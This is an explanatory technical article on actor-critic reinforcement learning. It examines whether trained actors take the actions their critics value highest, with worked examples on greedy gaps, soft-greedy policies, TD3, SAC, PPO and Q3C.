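# Do trained goal-reaching agents choose the actions their own value estimates rate highest?

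## Value estimates, greedy choice and the network that acts

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Many methods for controlling robots build the agent from two neural networks. The critic estimates how much future reward follows from an action in a given situation, and the actor outputs the action that the agent takes. Training pushes the actor towards actions with high critic values but doesn't guarantee that it picks the highest-valued action in every situation, although explanations of such agents often assume that it does. Anyone who hopes to predict an agent's behaviour from its critic needs to know whether this assumption holds for that agent.

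### States, actions and values

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains its subject using the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. At each time step the agent receives the *state* s, the numbers that describe the robot at that moment, such as its joint angles. It then takes an *action* a, here six torques between −1 and 1, one per joint. The simulator moves the robot to a next state s′ and returns a reward r, which in this task is higher the faster the robot runs. A *policy* π is the agent's rule for acting, which maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions.

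A single reward is a poor guide to whether an action was good, since a lunge that gains speed now may end in a fall. The agent therefore aims to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate reward of the same size.

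The *state value* V^π(s) is the average return from state s when the agent follows policy π. The *Q-function* Q^π(s,a) is the average return when the agent takes action a in state s, even if π would have chosen differently, and follows π from the next step on. V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s,a) over the actions that π takes in s.

Suppose an agent moves on a four-by-four grid with exits in two opposite corners. Every move gives a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The policy picks one of the four directions at random each time. From the cell just to the right of the top-left exit, the agent takes 14 moves on average to get out, so V^π = −14. The four Q-values there are −1 for left (into the exit), −15 for up (into the wall), −19 for down and −21 for right, and their average is −14.

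### The greedy rule and its guarantee

The *greedy action* in a state is the action with the highest Q-value, and the greedy policy takes it everywhere:

π′(s) = argmax_a Q^π(s,a)

In the example cell it goes left. Following this rule in all states at once gives a policy at least as good as the old one, even though each Q-value assumes that the agent goes back to the old policy after one step, and the greedy policy never does. This follows from the *policy improvement theorem*. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states it, if a new policy π′ satisfies Q^π(s,π′(s)) ≥ V^π(s) in every state s, then π′ is at least as good as π from every state.

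The proof works by repeated substitution. By assumption, using π′ for one step and π afterwards is no worse than using π throughout. The same assumption holds in the next state, so using π′ for the second step as well is also no worse. Repeating this shows that using π′ at every step is no worse than using π. The greedy policy meets the condition because V^π(s) is an average of Q-values, and the largest Q-value is never below that average.

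On the grid, the random walk has values from −14 to −22. One round of greedy improvement replaces it with a policy that takes the shortest way out from every cell, with values from −1 to −3. One round is usually not enough, so *policy iteration* alternates between computing the current policy's Q-function and switching to the policy that acts greedily on it. When a round doesn't improve the value of any state, the policy is optimal.

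The guarantee applies to the true Q^π. A trained critic only estimates Q^π, and where the estimate is wrong, the greedy action may be a bad one. The guarantee also doesn't require greedy choice. It holds for any new policy whose actions have Q-values of at least V^π, so an agent can keep improving with an actor that is never quite greedy. A high score on the task is therefore weak evidence that the actor picks the action its critic rates highest.

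### Why continuous actions call for an actor

An agent with four possible actions can follow the greedy rule by computing four Q-values and taking the action with the largest. Joint torques vary continuously, so an agent that controls them can't compute a Q-value for every action. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered dividing each torque into a few settings. An arm with seven joints and three settings per joint (full force one way, none, full force the other way) already has 3⁷ = 2,187 actions. With eleven settings per joint it has more than 19 million, and the best torque may still lie between two settings. The alternative is to search numerically for the maximum Q-value at every time step, which they judged too slow to be practical with large neural networks.

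Q-learning, the classic algorithm for discrete actions, must find the highest-valued action for every training example as well as for every action taken, because it trains its critic on the value of the best action in the next state. According to *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025), the actor removes both maximisations. It supplies the action to take, and the critic's training uses the value of the actor's next action instead of the maximum. The drawbacks are that there is a second network to tune and store, and that gradient steps can lead the actor to a local optimum.

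An actor of this kind is an example of *amortization*. Practitioners train one network to approximate the solution in every state, rather than solving a new maximisation each time. Choosing an action then takes a single pass through the network. The approximation may be excellent in some states and poor in others.

Four widely used actor-critic algorithms differ in the kind of critic they have.

In DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), introduced by Lillicrap and colleagues, an actor μ outputs one action per state and a critic estimates Q(s,a). The critic's training target, r + γQ(s′,μ(s′)), uses the actor's own next action, so the critic estimates returns under the actor's behaviour rather than the best possible behaviour. Lillicrap and colleagues compared the trained critic's estimates with the returns the agents actually obtained. The two agreed well on simple tasks and less well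 on harder ones, although the policies on the harder tasks were still good.

TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) keeps DDPG's deterministic actor and adds a second Q(s,a) critic. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), which introduced TD3, uses the two critics to limit *overestimation*, where a critic's value for an action is higher than the return the action really brings. The training target uses the lower of the two critics' values. The actor's loss uses only the first critic, as the thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, so a test of whether a TD3 agent takes "the critic's best action" must first define that phrase.

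SAC (soft actor-critic) also has two critics that score state-action pairs. Its actor outputs a probability distribution over actions, and its objective includes an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading that distribution out.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an exception because its critic estimates only the state value V(s). The actor learns from estimates of the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) puts PPO and an older method, A2C, in this class. A critic of this type doesn't estimate values for actions the agent did not take, so identifying the highest-valued action to compare with the actor's choice requires training a separate Q critic.

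All four are based on policy iteration but lack its convergence guarantee. Vernade and colleagues describe actor-critic learning as approximate policy iteration, in which the critic estimates the value of the current policy and the actor uses that estimate to improve the policy. They add that standard algorithms such as SAC and TD3 have no proof of convergence when the networks are deep.

### Goals and the contrastive critic

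In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives a goal g, such as an image of a block in the correct bin, along with the state. The policy becomes π(a|s,g), and the value functions become V(s,g) and Q(s,a,g). *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines the reward as the probability of being at the goal on the next step, multiplied by 1 − γ. Q(s,a,g) is then the probability that the agent is at g at a randomly chosen future moment, with near moments more likely to be chosen than distant ones. In continuous spaces, it is a probability density. With γ = 0.99, the chosen moment is 100 steps ahead on average.

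Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, estimates this quantity without ever computing a reward. One network turns the state-action pair into a list of numbers, the embedding φ(s,a), and another turns the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). The critic's score is their inner product:

f(s,a,g) = φ(s,a)·ψ(g)

During training, the algorithm draws a state and the action the agent took there from a store of past experience. It makes a true pair by matching them with the state the agent reached a random number of steps later in the same run. It makes a false pair by matching the same state and action with a future state from another, randomly drawn moment. It then adjusts both networks so that the score is high for true pairs and low for false ones.

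The score that results has an exact meaning. Write p(g|s,a) for the probability of finding g among the states that follow this state and action, and p(g) for its probability among future states in the store at large. If true and false pairs are equally common, the chance that a given pair is a true one is p(g|s,a) / (p(g|s,a) + p(g)). The training loss passes the score through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−f)) and treats the result as that chance. Setting the two equal and solving for f gives the best possible score:

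f(s,a,g) = log [ p(g|s,a) / p(g) ]

The score is the logarithm of how much likelier the goal is after this action than on average. A goal four times likelier than average gets a score of log 4, about 1.39, and one half as likely as average gets −0.69. The average is taken over the whole store of experience, not over the actions available in the state, so even a clumsy action may score well above zero close to the goal. Greedy choice depends only on the comparison between actions, and the goal's average probability, p(g), is the same for all of them, so the action with the highest score is also the one most likely to reach the goal. A difference of 0.69 between two scores means that the higher-scoring action makes the goal twice as likely as the other.

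This reading depends on the loss. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, use a variant called InfoNCE, which compares the scores of one state-action pair across a batch of candidate future states and is lowest when the true future state scores far above the rest. Adding the same number to all the scores of one state-action pair leaves that loss unchanged, but it would distort the comparison between two actions for a single goal, which greedy choice needs. They therefore add a penalty that constrains the overall level of the scores. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, instead compare many state-action pairs for one future state, so any leftover constant depends only on the goal and doesn't affect the ranking of actions.

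The store mixes experience from runs with many different goals, so, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, the critic estimates the chance of reaching g if the agent goes on to behave like that mixture, not if it keeps heading for g. The policy improvement theorem does not cover this case directly. They prove an approximate version for small, finite problems with a perfect critic, provided that training discards every run whose probability differs by more than a fraction ε between the goal it was given and the goal it reached. The new policy can then be worse than the old by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that is 198ε, and since the return cannot exceed about 1, the bound is informative only for ε below roughly half a percent. They left the filter out of their main experiments because it could hurt performance. The method still works well in practice. Among those they compared, it was the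 only one to solve the hardest task with state inputs, moving an object from one bin to another with a robot arm.

### Two networks, one question

Like the other agents, contrastive agents with continuous actions have an actor, a network that takes the state and the goal and outputs a distribution over actions. Eysenbach and colleagues describe the policy as choosing the action whose embedding lies closest to the goal's, which is a fair description of what the training aims for. When there are only a few discrete actions, the action probabilities can be computed directly from the critic's scores, and Bastankhah and colleagues give the formula. For continuous actions they train an actor, which favors the actions the critic scores highly only to the extent that training has taught it to.

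In DDPG, the agent's action at each step is the actor's output plus random noise for exploration. The algorithm uses the critic only to update the networks. Once training is over, deleting the critic would not change the agent's actions.

The critic's values and the actor's actions come from two different networks, so the actor will not necessarily take an action to which the critic assigns a high value. Only measurements on the trained agent can show how closely the actor's choice matches the action with the highest critic value, and in which states.

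## What the actor's training loss asks for

Policy iteration updates the policy to choose the greedy action in every state. With continuous actions, this requires a global maximisation at every step. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Silver, Lever and colleagues, 2014) proposed moving the policy a small distance in the direction that increases the critic's value instead, which takes less computation. DDPG and TD3 train their actors this way, and SAC uses a version for actors that output a distribution. These updates leave out the maximisation that makes the policy greedy in policy iteration.

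### From the objective to the update

Write the actor as π_θ, where θ stands for the network's weights. Training draws a batch of N states s₁, …, s_N from the store of past experience and raises the average critic value of the actor's actions in them:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ Q(sᵢ, π_θ(sᵢ))

The actor's training loss is −J(θ), where J(θ) for a goal-conditioned agent is the average of Q(s, π_θ(s,g), g) over pairs of state and goal. The critic's weights stay fixed during this step, so θ affects J only through the actions. By the chain rule, the rate at which each term in the average changes with θ is the rate at which the action changes with θ times the rate at which the critic's value changes with the action.

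∇_θ J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇_θ π_θ(sᵢ) · ∇_a Q(sᵢ,a), evaluated at a = π_θ(sᵢ)

The update adds a small multiple of this gradient to θ.

Suppose an actor has a single weight θ and outputs the action a = θs, and the critic is Q = −(a − 1)², so the greedy action is 1. In the state s = 2 with θ = 0.1, the actor outputs 0.2. The critic's slope there is 1.6, and the action changes by 2 for each unit of θ, so the gradient of Q with respect to θ is 3.2. A step of size 0.01 raises θ to 0.132 and the action to 0.264, which raises the critic's value from −0.64 to about −0.54. The calculation used the critic's slope at 0.2 but did not use its value at 1.

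A step like this changes which states the agent visits, so it isn't obvious that it improves the return. The main theorem of Silver and colleagues is that, with the true Q-function, the formula is exactly the gradient of the expected return if each state is weighted by how often the current policy visits it, with later visits discounted. When the states come from stored data collected by other policies, they use the formula as an approximation that leaves out one term. They warn that a step computed from a learned critic may not even be in a direction that increases the return.

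Silver and colleagues also describe *compatible* critics, which keep the gradient exact. A compatible critic is a linear function of the action, and its slopes at the actor's current choices are the best fit to the true slopes. If actions have no bounds, a sloping linear function has no maximum, so an agent with such a critic has no greedy action. Silver and colleagues concede that the critic predicts values badly far from the actor's choice, but they consider it an effective local critic. The theory behind the actor's update is about raising the return and doesn't involve the greedy action.

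*Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (Wen, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compares the classic algorithms by how each updates its policy and its critic. Actor-critic methods update the policy with a gradient step. Replacing that step with a jump straight to the greedy policy for the current critic turns actor-critic learning into Q-learning, or into policy iteration if the critic is also exact.

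### One action for two states

Because J is an average, a gain in one state can pay for a loss in another. Suppose an actor must give the same action a in two states. In state 1 the critic's value is −(a − 1)², so the greedy action is 1. In state 2 it is −(a + 1)², so the greedy action is −1. The highest value available is 0 in both. If state 1 makes up a fraction w of the training states, the objective is

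J(a) = −w(a − 1)² − (1 − w)(a + 1)²

Setting its derivative to zero gives a = 2w − 1.

| Weights of states 1 and 2 | Best single action | Greedy gap in state 1 | Greedy gap in state 2 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |

The loss is at its global minimum in both rows, so further training would change nothing. At a = 0.8, the critic's slope is 0.4 in state 1 and −3.6 in state 2. Weighting these slopes gives 0.36 and −0.36, which cancel. The shared action isn't the best one for either state, but no change to it would raise the average value. The lopsided weights also cut the average gap from 1 to 0.36 while more than tripling the gap in the rarer state. A low average gap is therefore a poor guide to the gap in unusual situations.

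The example exaggerates the conflict, because a real actor can give different actions in different states. A milder conflict arises when two states give the network very similar inputs but have greedy actions that are far apart. The network's output changes gradually with its input, so in both states it may produce an action somewhere between the two greedy ones. If the agent's sensors miss the feature that distinguishes the states, the actor must treat them identically, as in the example.

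The weights on states are a by-product of how practitioners collect and sample data. Wen and colleagues point out that one standard form of actor-critic learning weights states by how often a run starts in them, while another weights them by how often the policy visits them. When states compete for the same network parameters, this choice alone can change the action the actor takes in a given state.

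### The policy-compatibility gap

Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, give this conflict between states a name and a formula. They study learning from fixed data in problems where one action is an entire curve, such as a robot's trajectory over the next second. Their algorithm picks one smooth policy with a high average critic value, and they ask how far that policy can fall short of the best choice in each state separately. Part of the answer is the *policy-compatibility gap*. For policies π in a given class and a state S from the distribution of next states in the data, it is

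Δ(Q) = E[ max_π Q(S,π(S)) ] − max_π E[ Q(S,π(S)) ]

The first term takes the maximum inside the average, so each state can use its own policy from the class, while the second term uses one policy for all states. (The original uses suprema instead of maxima to cover cases where no policy attains the highest value.) In the two-state example, the class consists of the constant actions and the maximum in each state is 0, so Δ is 1 with equal weights and 0.36 with weights 0.9 and 0.1. These values match the average gaps in the table.

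Lin and colleagues prove that the trained policy's average shortfall is at most Δ plus three other amounts, which come from estimating the average on limited data, an optimiser that stops short of the best policy, and a penalty on rough policies. More data, a better optimiser and a weaker penalty shrink these amounts respectively. Δ depends only on the critic, the class of policies and the distribution of states, so better training does not reduce it. It is zero if some policy in the class picks the best available action in every state. Otherwise it is at most the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the best actions and those of the nearest policy in the class, multiplied by how steeply the critic's estimate changes with the action.

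Both maxima in the formula range over policies in the class, so Δ doesn't count actions that no policy in the class can produce. A test based on Δ can therefore understate the full greedy gap, which is measured against all actions. Suppose the shared action in the equal-weights example can't go beyond ±0.5. The best available value is then −0.25 in each state and the best compromise still scores −1, so Δ is 0.75, while the full greedy gap is still 1.

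The idea goes back to 2007, when Antos, Munos and Szepesvári, in *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs*, replaced greedy selection with a search through a restricted set of policies for the one with the highest total critic value over the states in the data. Their reasons were both computational and statistical. They proved that even when the critics come from a class simple enough to learn, maximising them over actions can produce a class of functions too complex to learn. Restricting the policies limits this complexity.

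Antos and colleagues measure the effect of the restriction with a quantity they write as e*. For each possible critic, the best policy in the set is the one that comes closest on average to the critic's maximum in each state, and e* is the largest average shortfall that remains across all critics. The shortfall is measured against the maximum over all actions, so for the critic with the ±0.5 limit it is the full 1. They prove a bound on the final loss in performance that includes e* as a term, which neither more data nor more iterations reduce. A larger set of policies lowers e* but raises the error from estimating with limited data. In their analysis, some departure from greedy choice is therefore deliberate.

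### Local slopes, missing states and a moving critic

Even an actor with a separate output for every state can miss the greedy action, because the update uses only the critic's slope at the current action. For example, if Q = −(a² − 1)² + 0.25a in some state, the critic has a peak near a = −0.97 with a value of about −0.25 and a higher one near a = 1.03 with a value of about 0.25. The valley between them is near a = −0.06. An actor that starts at −0.5 moves left, where the value is higher, and stops at the lower peak because the slope there is zero. This leaves a greedy gap of about 0.5 that further small steps won't close.

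Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, define an actor's suboptimality in a state as exactly this greedy gap. They expect several peaks in Q in tasks such as fine manipulation with a robot hand, and in locomotion where some ranges of action are unsafe. They also explain that a bigger actor network may not help, because the peaks lie in the space of actions and adding weights to the actor doesn't alter them. Neural networks often train well despite losses with many local optima, but that is partly because a network with many weights has many good solutions and many ways out of bad ones.

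States that training never samples have no weight in J, so the actor's behaviour there depends on how the network generalises from other states. In a goal-conditioned agent, the same is true of state-goal pairs that training never samples, even if the state and the goal are each common. The critic may also have had little training on such pairs, so its greedy action there may be unreliable.

The critic also changes while the actor is still moving toward the greedy action. Suppose the greedy action in some state moves by 0.01 between actor updates, the critic's value is minus the squared distance from it, and each actor update has step size 0.05. Every update then removes a tenth of the remaining distance. The actor ends up trailing by 0.1, because at that distance each update recovers the 0.01 that the greedy action has moved, and its value gap is 0.01. If the greedy action moves ten times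 as fast, the actor trails by 1 and the value gap is also 1. Jain and colleagues describe this shifting of the critic as a further obstacle for the actor. TD3 updates its actor less often than its critic so that the actor follows more reliable gradients, but this also gives the critic longer to change between actor updates.

### Losses with other terms

Some actors have a training objective whose best solution isn't the greedy action even in a single state with a fixed critic. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, add an entropy bonus to the objective of SAC's actor, which in one state becomes

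E[Q(s,a)] + τ · (entropy of π(·|s))

where the average runs over the actor's own actions and τ, the temperature, sets the value of randomness. This expression equals a constant minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to the distribution proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ). The divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are the same. The best actor is therefore the *soft-greedy* policy, which picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ).

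For a critic with Q = −(a − 1)² and no bounds on the action, the soft-greedy policy is a bell curve centred on 1, and its variance and average greedy gap are both τ/2. At τ = 0.2, a perfectly trained actor therefore has an average gap of 0.1. With six independent action dimensions of this shape (the Half-Cheetah has six joints), the gap is 0.6. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), a second paper on the method, notes that the objective approaches the ordinary one as the temperature goes to zero. An entropy bonus doesn't remove the problem of local peaks either. According to Jain and colleagues, a stochastic actor can get stuck at a distribution that doesn't fully match the soft-greedy one.

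Offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything new, often adds an imitation term. The critic may overestimate actions that are absent from the data, and no new experience will correct it. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added to TD3's actor loss the squared distance between the actor's action and the one in the dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes the result, TD3+BC (BC for behaviour cloning), as

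loss = −λ · E[Q(s,π(s))] + E[‖π(s) − a‖²]

Here (s,a) is a state and action from the dataset, and λ sets how much the critic's value counts. If the critic's value in a state is −(a − 1)², the greedy action is 1. If the dataset always has the action 0 in that state, the output that minimizes the loss is λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the actor outputs 0.5 and has a gap of 0.25. With λ = 4 it outputs 0.8 and has a gap of 0.04. With this one change to the actor's loss, TD3 matched the best offline algorithms of the time, so an actor whose loss keeps it from the greedy action can still perform very well.

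Since PPO's critic estimates only V(s), there is no maximum over action values to fall short of and no function of the action whose slope the actor could climb. Silver and colleagues describe how an older actor-critic method works with a critic of this type. After each step it computes the temporal-difference error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which measures how much better the step turned out than the critic predicted. With V(s) = 5, a reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and V(s′) = 4.5, δ is 0.455. The update then makes the action that the agent took more likely in that state, and a negative δ would make it less likely. PPO builds its advantage estimates from errors of the same kind. Its actor learns from actions that the agent has tried, one sample at a time, and never from a comparison of all the actions available. If a researcher trains a separate Q critic afterwards and finds that a PPO actor agrees with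 it, the agreement is a finding about the outcome of training, since the actor's loss never contained that critic.

### When the actor would be greedy

The plain objective J leads to greedy choice if the actor is flexible enough to represent the greedy policy, training gives every state positive weight, the critic stays fixed, and training reaches the global optimum. In each state s, Q(s,π(s)) is at most the highest value available there, so J is at most the average of those highest values. The greedy policy reaches this bound, and any policy that chooses a lower-valued action in a state with positive weight falls below it. Every global optimum is therefore greedy.

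If the actor in the two-state example can choose a separate action in each state, its actions converge to 1 and −1 whatever the weights are, but the weights affect how long this takes. Under plain gradient ascent from 0 with step size 0.1 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the gap after 20 updates is about 0.0004 in the common state and 0.45 in the rare one. Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as using an actor with too little flexibility, and the largest gaps are again in rare states.

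*Reinforcement Learning by Value-Gradients* (Fairbank, 2008) considers tasks without randomness whose dynamics the programmer knows. It calls a network *ideal* if it has enough freedom, and a strong enough learning algorithm, to meet its training objective exactly. If an ideal actor trains to convergence while the critic stays fixed, it becomes the greedy policy. The actor is then redundant, because the programmer could compute greedy actions from the critic instead and have the same algorithm.

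Fairbank makes a matching argument that the critic is redundant if the actor stays fixed while an ideal critic trains to convergence. The critic's slopes then equal the true ones, which the programmer could calculate directly from the known dynamics. The analysis covers only these two cases. Algorithms such as DDPG and TD3 alternate between short updates of both networks, so neither argument shows that their actors are greedy.

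Fairbank and Alonso (2012), in *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, say the actor's update is meant to make the actor behave more like a greedy policy. They treat the two as equivalent only if the actor is flexible enough and trains to completion between critic updates. In their example, a task with two decisions from a fixed starting point, the actor has one free weight for each decision, so it can match the greedy policy exactly. With a greedy policy, several standard methods for training the critic make its weights diverge in this task. Because the actor can be exactly greedy, the result also applies to actor-critic agents. Making an actor greedier during training is therefore not always an improvement.

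### Critics with a built-in maximum

Some agents take the critic's highest-valued action by construction. A deep Q-network (DQN), which handles tasks with a modest number of discrete actions, compares the values of all available actions and picks the highest. Apart from random exploration, its greedy gap is zero in every state, including states it has never seen.

The algorithm Q3C, from *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, brings this property to continuous actions by restricting the form of the critic. For each state, one network proposes N actions, the *control points* â₁, …, â_N, and another network assigns them values q₁, …, q_N. The critic's value for any other action is a weighted average of these:

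Q(s,a) = Σᵢ wᵢqᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / ( |a − âᵢ|² + cᵢ(q_max − qᵢ) )

Here q_max is the largest of the values, and the constants cᵢ control smoothing. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so Q never exceeds q_max. As the action a approaches the best control point, both terms in that point's denominator go to zero, its weight grows without limit, and Q approaches q_max. The maximum over all actions therefore lies at a control point, and the agent finds it by comparing N values.

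Suppose there are two control points, one at a = −1 with value 0 and one at a = 1 with value 1, and both constants are 1. The critic's value is 1 at a = 1, about 0.67 at a = 0 and 0.2 at a = −1. The smoothing raises the value at the worse control point from 0 to 0.2 but can't move the maximum.

The control points come from an older method called wire-fitting, which had given poor results with deep networks before Q3C adapted it. Some other critics with a built-in maximum require Q to be quadratic in the action, which gives a formula for the maximum but allows only one peak. With enough control points, Q3C's critic can approximate any continuous function of the action in a given state. In experiments, Q3C performed about as well as TD3 on standard simulated control tasks. It did better where limits on the allowed actions make the critic's values jagged, which is also where gradient steps are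 most likely to leave an actor on a lower peak. Q3C guarantees that the agent takes the action its critic rates highest, but it doesn't guarantee that the ratings are accurate, so the agent will take an overestimated action if the error is large enough to give that action the highest value.

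## Deciding what counts as greedy

Agents built on Q3C or DQN are greedy by construction, but agents with a separate actor need testing. The tester must first decide which value estimate counts as the agent's own, what rule the actor should follow, how to measure departures from that rule, and which states to check. Changing any one of these choices can make the same trained networks fail instead of pass.

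### The agent's own value estimate

A TD3 agent has four value estimates, one from each of its two critics and one from a *target copy* of each critic. The copy's weights slowly follow those of the trained critic. A common setting moves them 0.5% of the way towards the current critic's weights at each update, so the copy reflects roughly the last 200 updates. *Low-power analogue neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the target copy scores the next action when the critic trains, while the actor trains on the current critic.

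Suppose the two current critics score three actions as follows, and the actor takes action A.

| Action | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Lower of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 |
| C | 7.5 | 11 | 7.5 | 9.25 |

The actor is exactly greedy under critic 1, which rates the actor's chosen action highest. If we use the lower of the two critics' values for each action, the best action is B, and its value is 2 higher than that of the actor's choice. If we use the average, the best action is C, and its value is 1.25 higher.

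The lower of two critics' values equals their mean minus one standard deviation, so using it penalises actions on which the critics disagree. In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) subtracted up to 2.5 standard deviations when training one kind of agent, but only one when the agent was choosing actions to collect data. An agent like this uses one value estimate in training and another when choosing actions.

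The right estimate for testing whether training has made the actor greedy is the one in the actor's loss, which is critic 1 for TD3 and the lower of the two current critics for SAC. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a goal-reaching agent whose actor used one of two critics, drawn at random, for each update. Its loss therefore favours actions with a high average value across the two critics, but their plots rank the agent's actions by the lower value. A greedy gap computed from the lower value would mix the actor's failure to maximise the average with the critics' disagreement.

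Using the target copy can show a gap where none exists. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied two agents of the DQN family on 15 Atari video games. It compared the current network's greedy action with that of a copy one update older, on states from the agents' stored experience. The two actions differed in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for the other. These agents take the current network's greedy action by construction, so a tester who used the older copy would wrongly report a gap. In Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the score had stopped improving.

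Those figures come from agents with discrete actions, although Schaul and colleagues mention preliminary signs of similar changes in some actor-critic agents. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how the outputs of both the actor and the critic shift after each training batch, even for states that weren't in the batch. A tester should therefore take both networks from the same *checkpoint*, a copy of all the networks saved at one point in training, and repeat the test on several checkpoints.

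A critic that estimates only V(s) needs a one-step look-ahead:

Q(s,a) ≈ r(s,a) + γV(s′)

Finding the greedy action from a state-value critic requires a simulator or a learned model that predicts the reward and the next state. If two actions bring the same reward and lead to states valued at 5.00 and 4.95, then at γ = 0.99 the actions' values differ by about 0.05. An error slightly larger than that in one predicted reward can reverse their order, so which action counts as greedy depends on the model as well as the critic.

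### The rule the actor should follow

For DDPG and TD3, the natural rule is to count an action as greedy if the critic gives it the highest value, because their actors are trained only to maximize that value. An optimal SAC actor is instead soft-greedy, meaning it favors higher-valued actions without always choosing the highest. The two rules can lead to very different conclusions.

If the critic scores a state's four actions at 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, then at τ = 0.1 their weights exp(Q/τ), relative to the best action's, are 1, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.14. They add up to about 1.87, so the best action has probability 1/1.87, or 53%.

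| Critic value | Probability at τ = 0.1 | Probability at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53.4% | 99.99% |
| 0.8 | 19.7% | 0.005% |
| 0.8 | 19.7% | 0.005% |
| 0.7 | 7.2% | almost 0 |
| **Expected gap** | **0.054** | **0.00001** |

At τ = 0.1, a test of the hard maximum would count this actor as wrong almost half the time, even though no change to the actor could lower its loss. At τ = 0.01, the two rules are practically the same. *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) treats this departure from greedy choice as a temperature error, separate from the critic's error. A tester can do the same. If a SAC actor's measured gap in this state is 0.07, the temperature accounts for 0.054 of it, and only the remaining 0.016 needs another explanation.

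The comparison has to use the temperature τ at the tested checkpoint, because many SAC agents, including those of Marino and colleagues, adjust it during training to keep the actor's randomness near a set level. The tester must also decide whether to score actions sampled from the actor or its mean action, which can have a much smaller gap.

With continuous actions, the soft-greedy policy may have several peaks, but a typical SAC actor outputs a bell curve, which has only one. Marino and colleagues therefore compare the actor with the best bell curve for the state. Their *amortization gap* is how much higher that curve scores than the actor's on SAC's objective, including the entropy bonus. An actor with an amortization gap of zero can still differ from the soft-greedy policy.

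For offline agents whose losses include an imitation term, a fairer rule counts an action as greedy if the critic rates it highest among actions that resemble the data. Lin, Shan and colleagues train a network purely to imitate the dataset, draw N candidate actions from it, and take the one the critic scores highest. A larger N makes the rule stricter, because the best of N random candidates outranks, on average, a fraction N/(N + 1) of the actions the network might propose, which is 80% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 32.

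The gap under this rule can be negative. If the best candidate scores 0.8 and the actor takes an unusual action that scores 0.85, the gap is −0.05, even if some other action scores 0.9. Lin, Shan and colleagues also measured how often actors leave the data-like region. They drew a boundary that should contain about 95% of the imitation network's actions. In one task, an actor trained partly on the critic's value chose actions outside the boundary 16.8% of the time, compared with 6.8% for an actor trained only to imitate. They drew the boundary in a two-dimensional projection of the actions, so an action inside it may still be unusual in ways the projection doesn't capture.

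### The greedy gap and its alternatives

For an actor that outputs a single action, the greedy gap in state s is

G(s) = max_a Q(s,a) − Q(s,π(s))

For an actor that outputs a distribution, the second term becomes the average critic value over that distribution. *Neural Actor–Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (2026) uses "greedy gap" in this second sense, but with the true Q-function, which can be used in a proof but isn't available to a tester. If the tester's search misses the action the critic rates highest, the measured gap will be too small.

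A simpler measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of states in which the actor takes the greedy action. With continuous actions it needs a tolerance, because two real numbers almost never match exactly. The measure is weak because it counts every disagreement equally, however much value the actor loses. An actor that loses 0.001 of value in 40 of 100 states has an agreement rate of 60% and an average gap of 0.0004. An actor that loses 1.0 in 2 of 100 states has an agreement rate of 98%, but its average gap is 0.02, 50 times larger.

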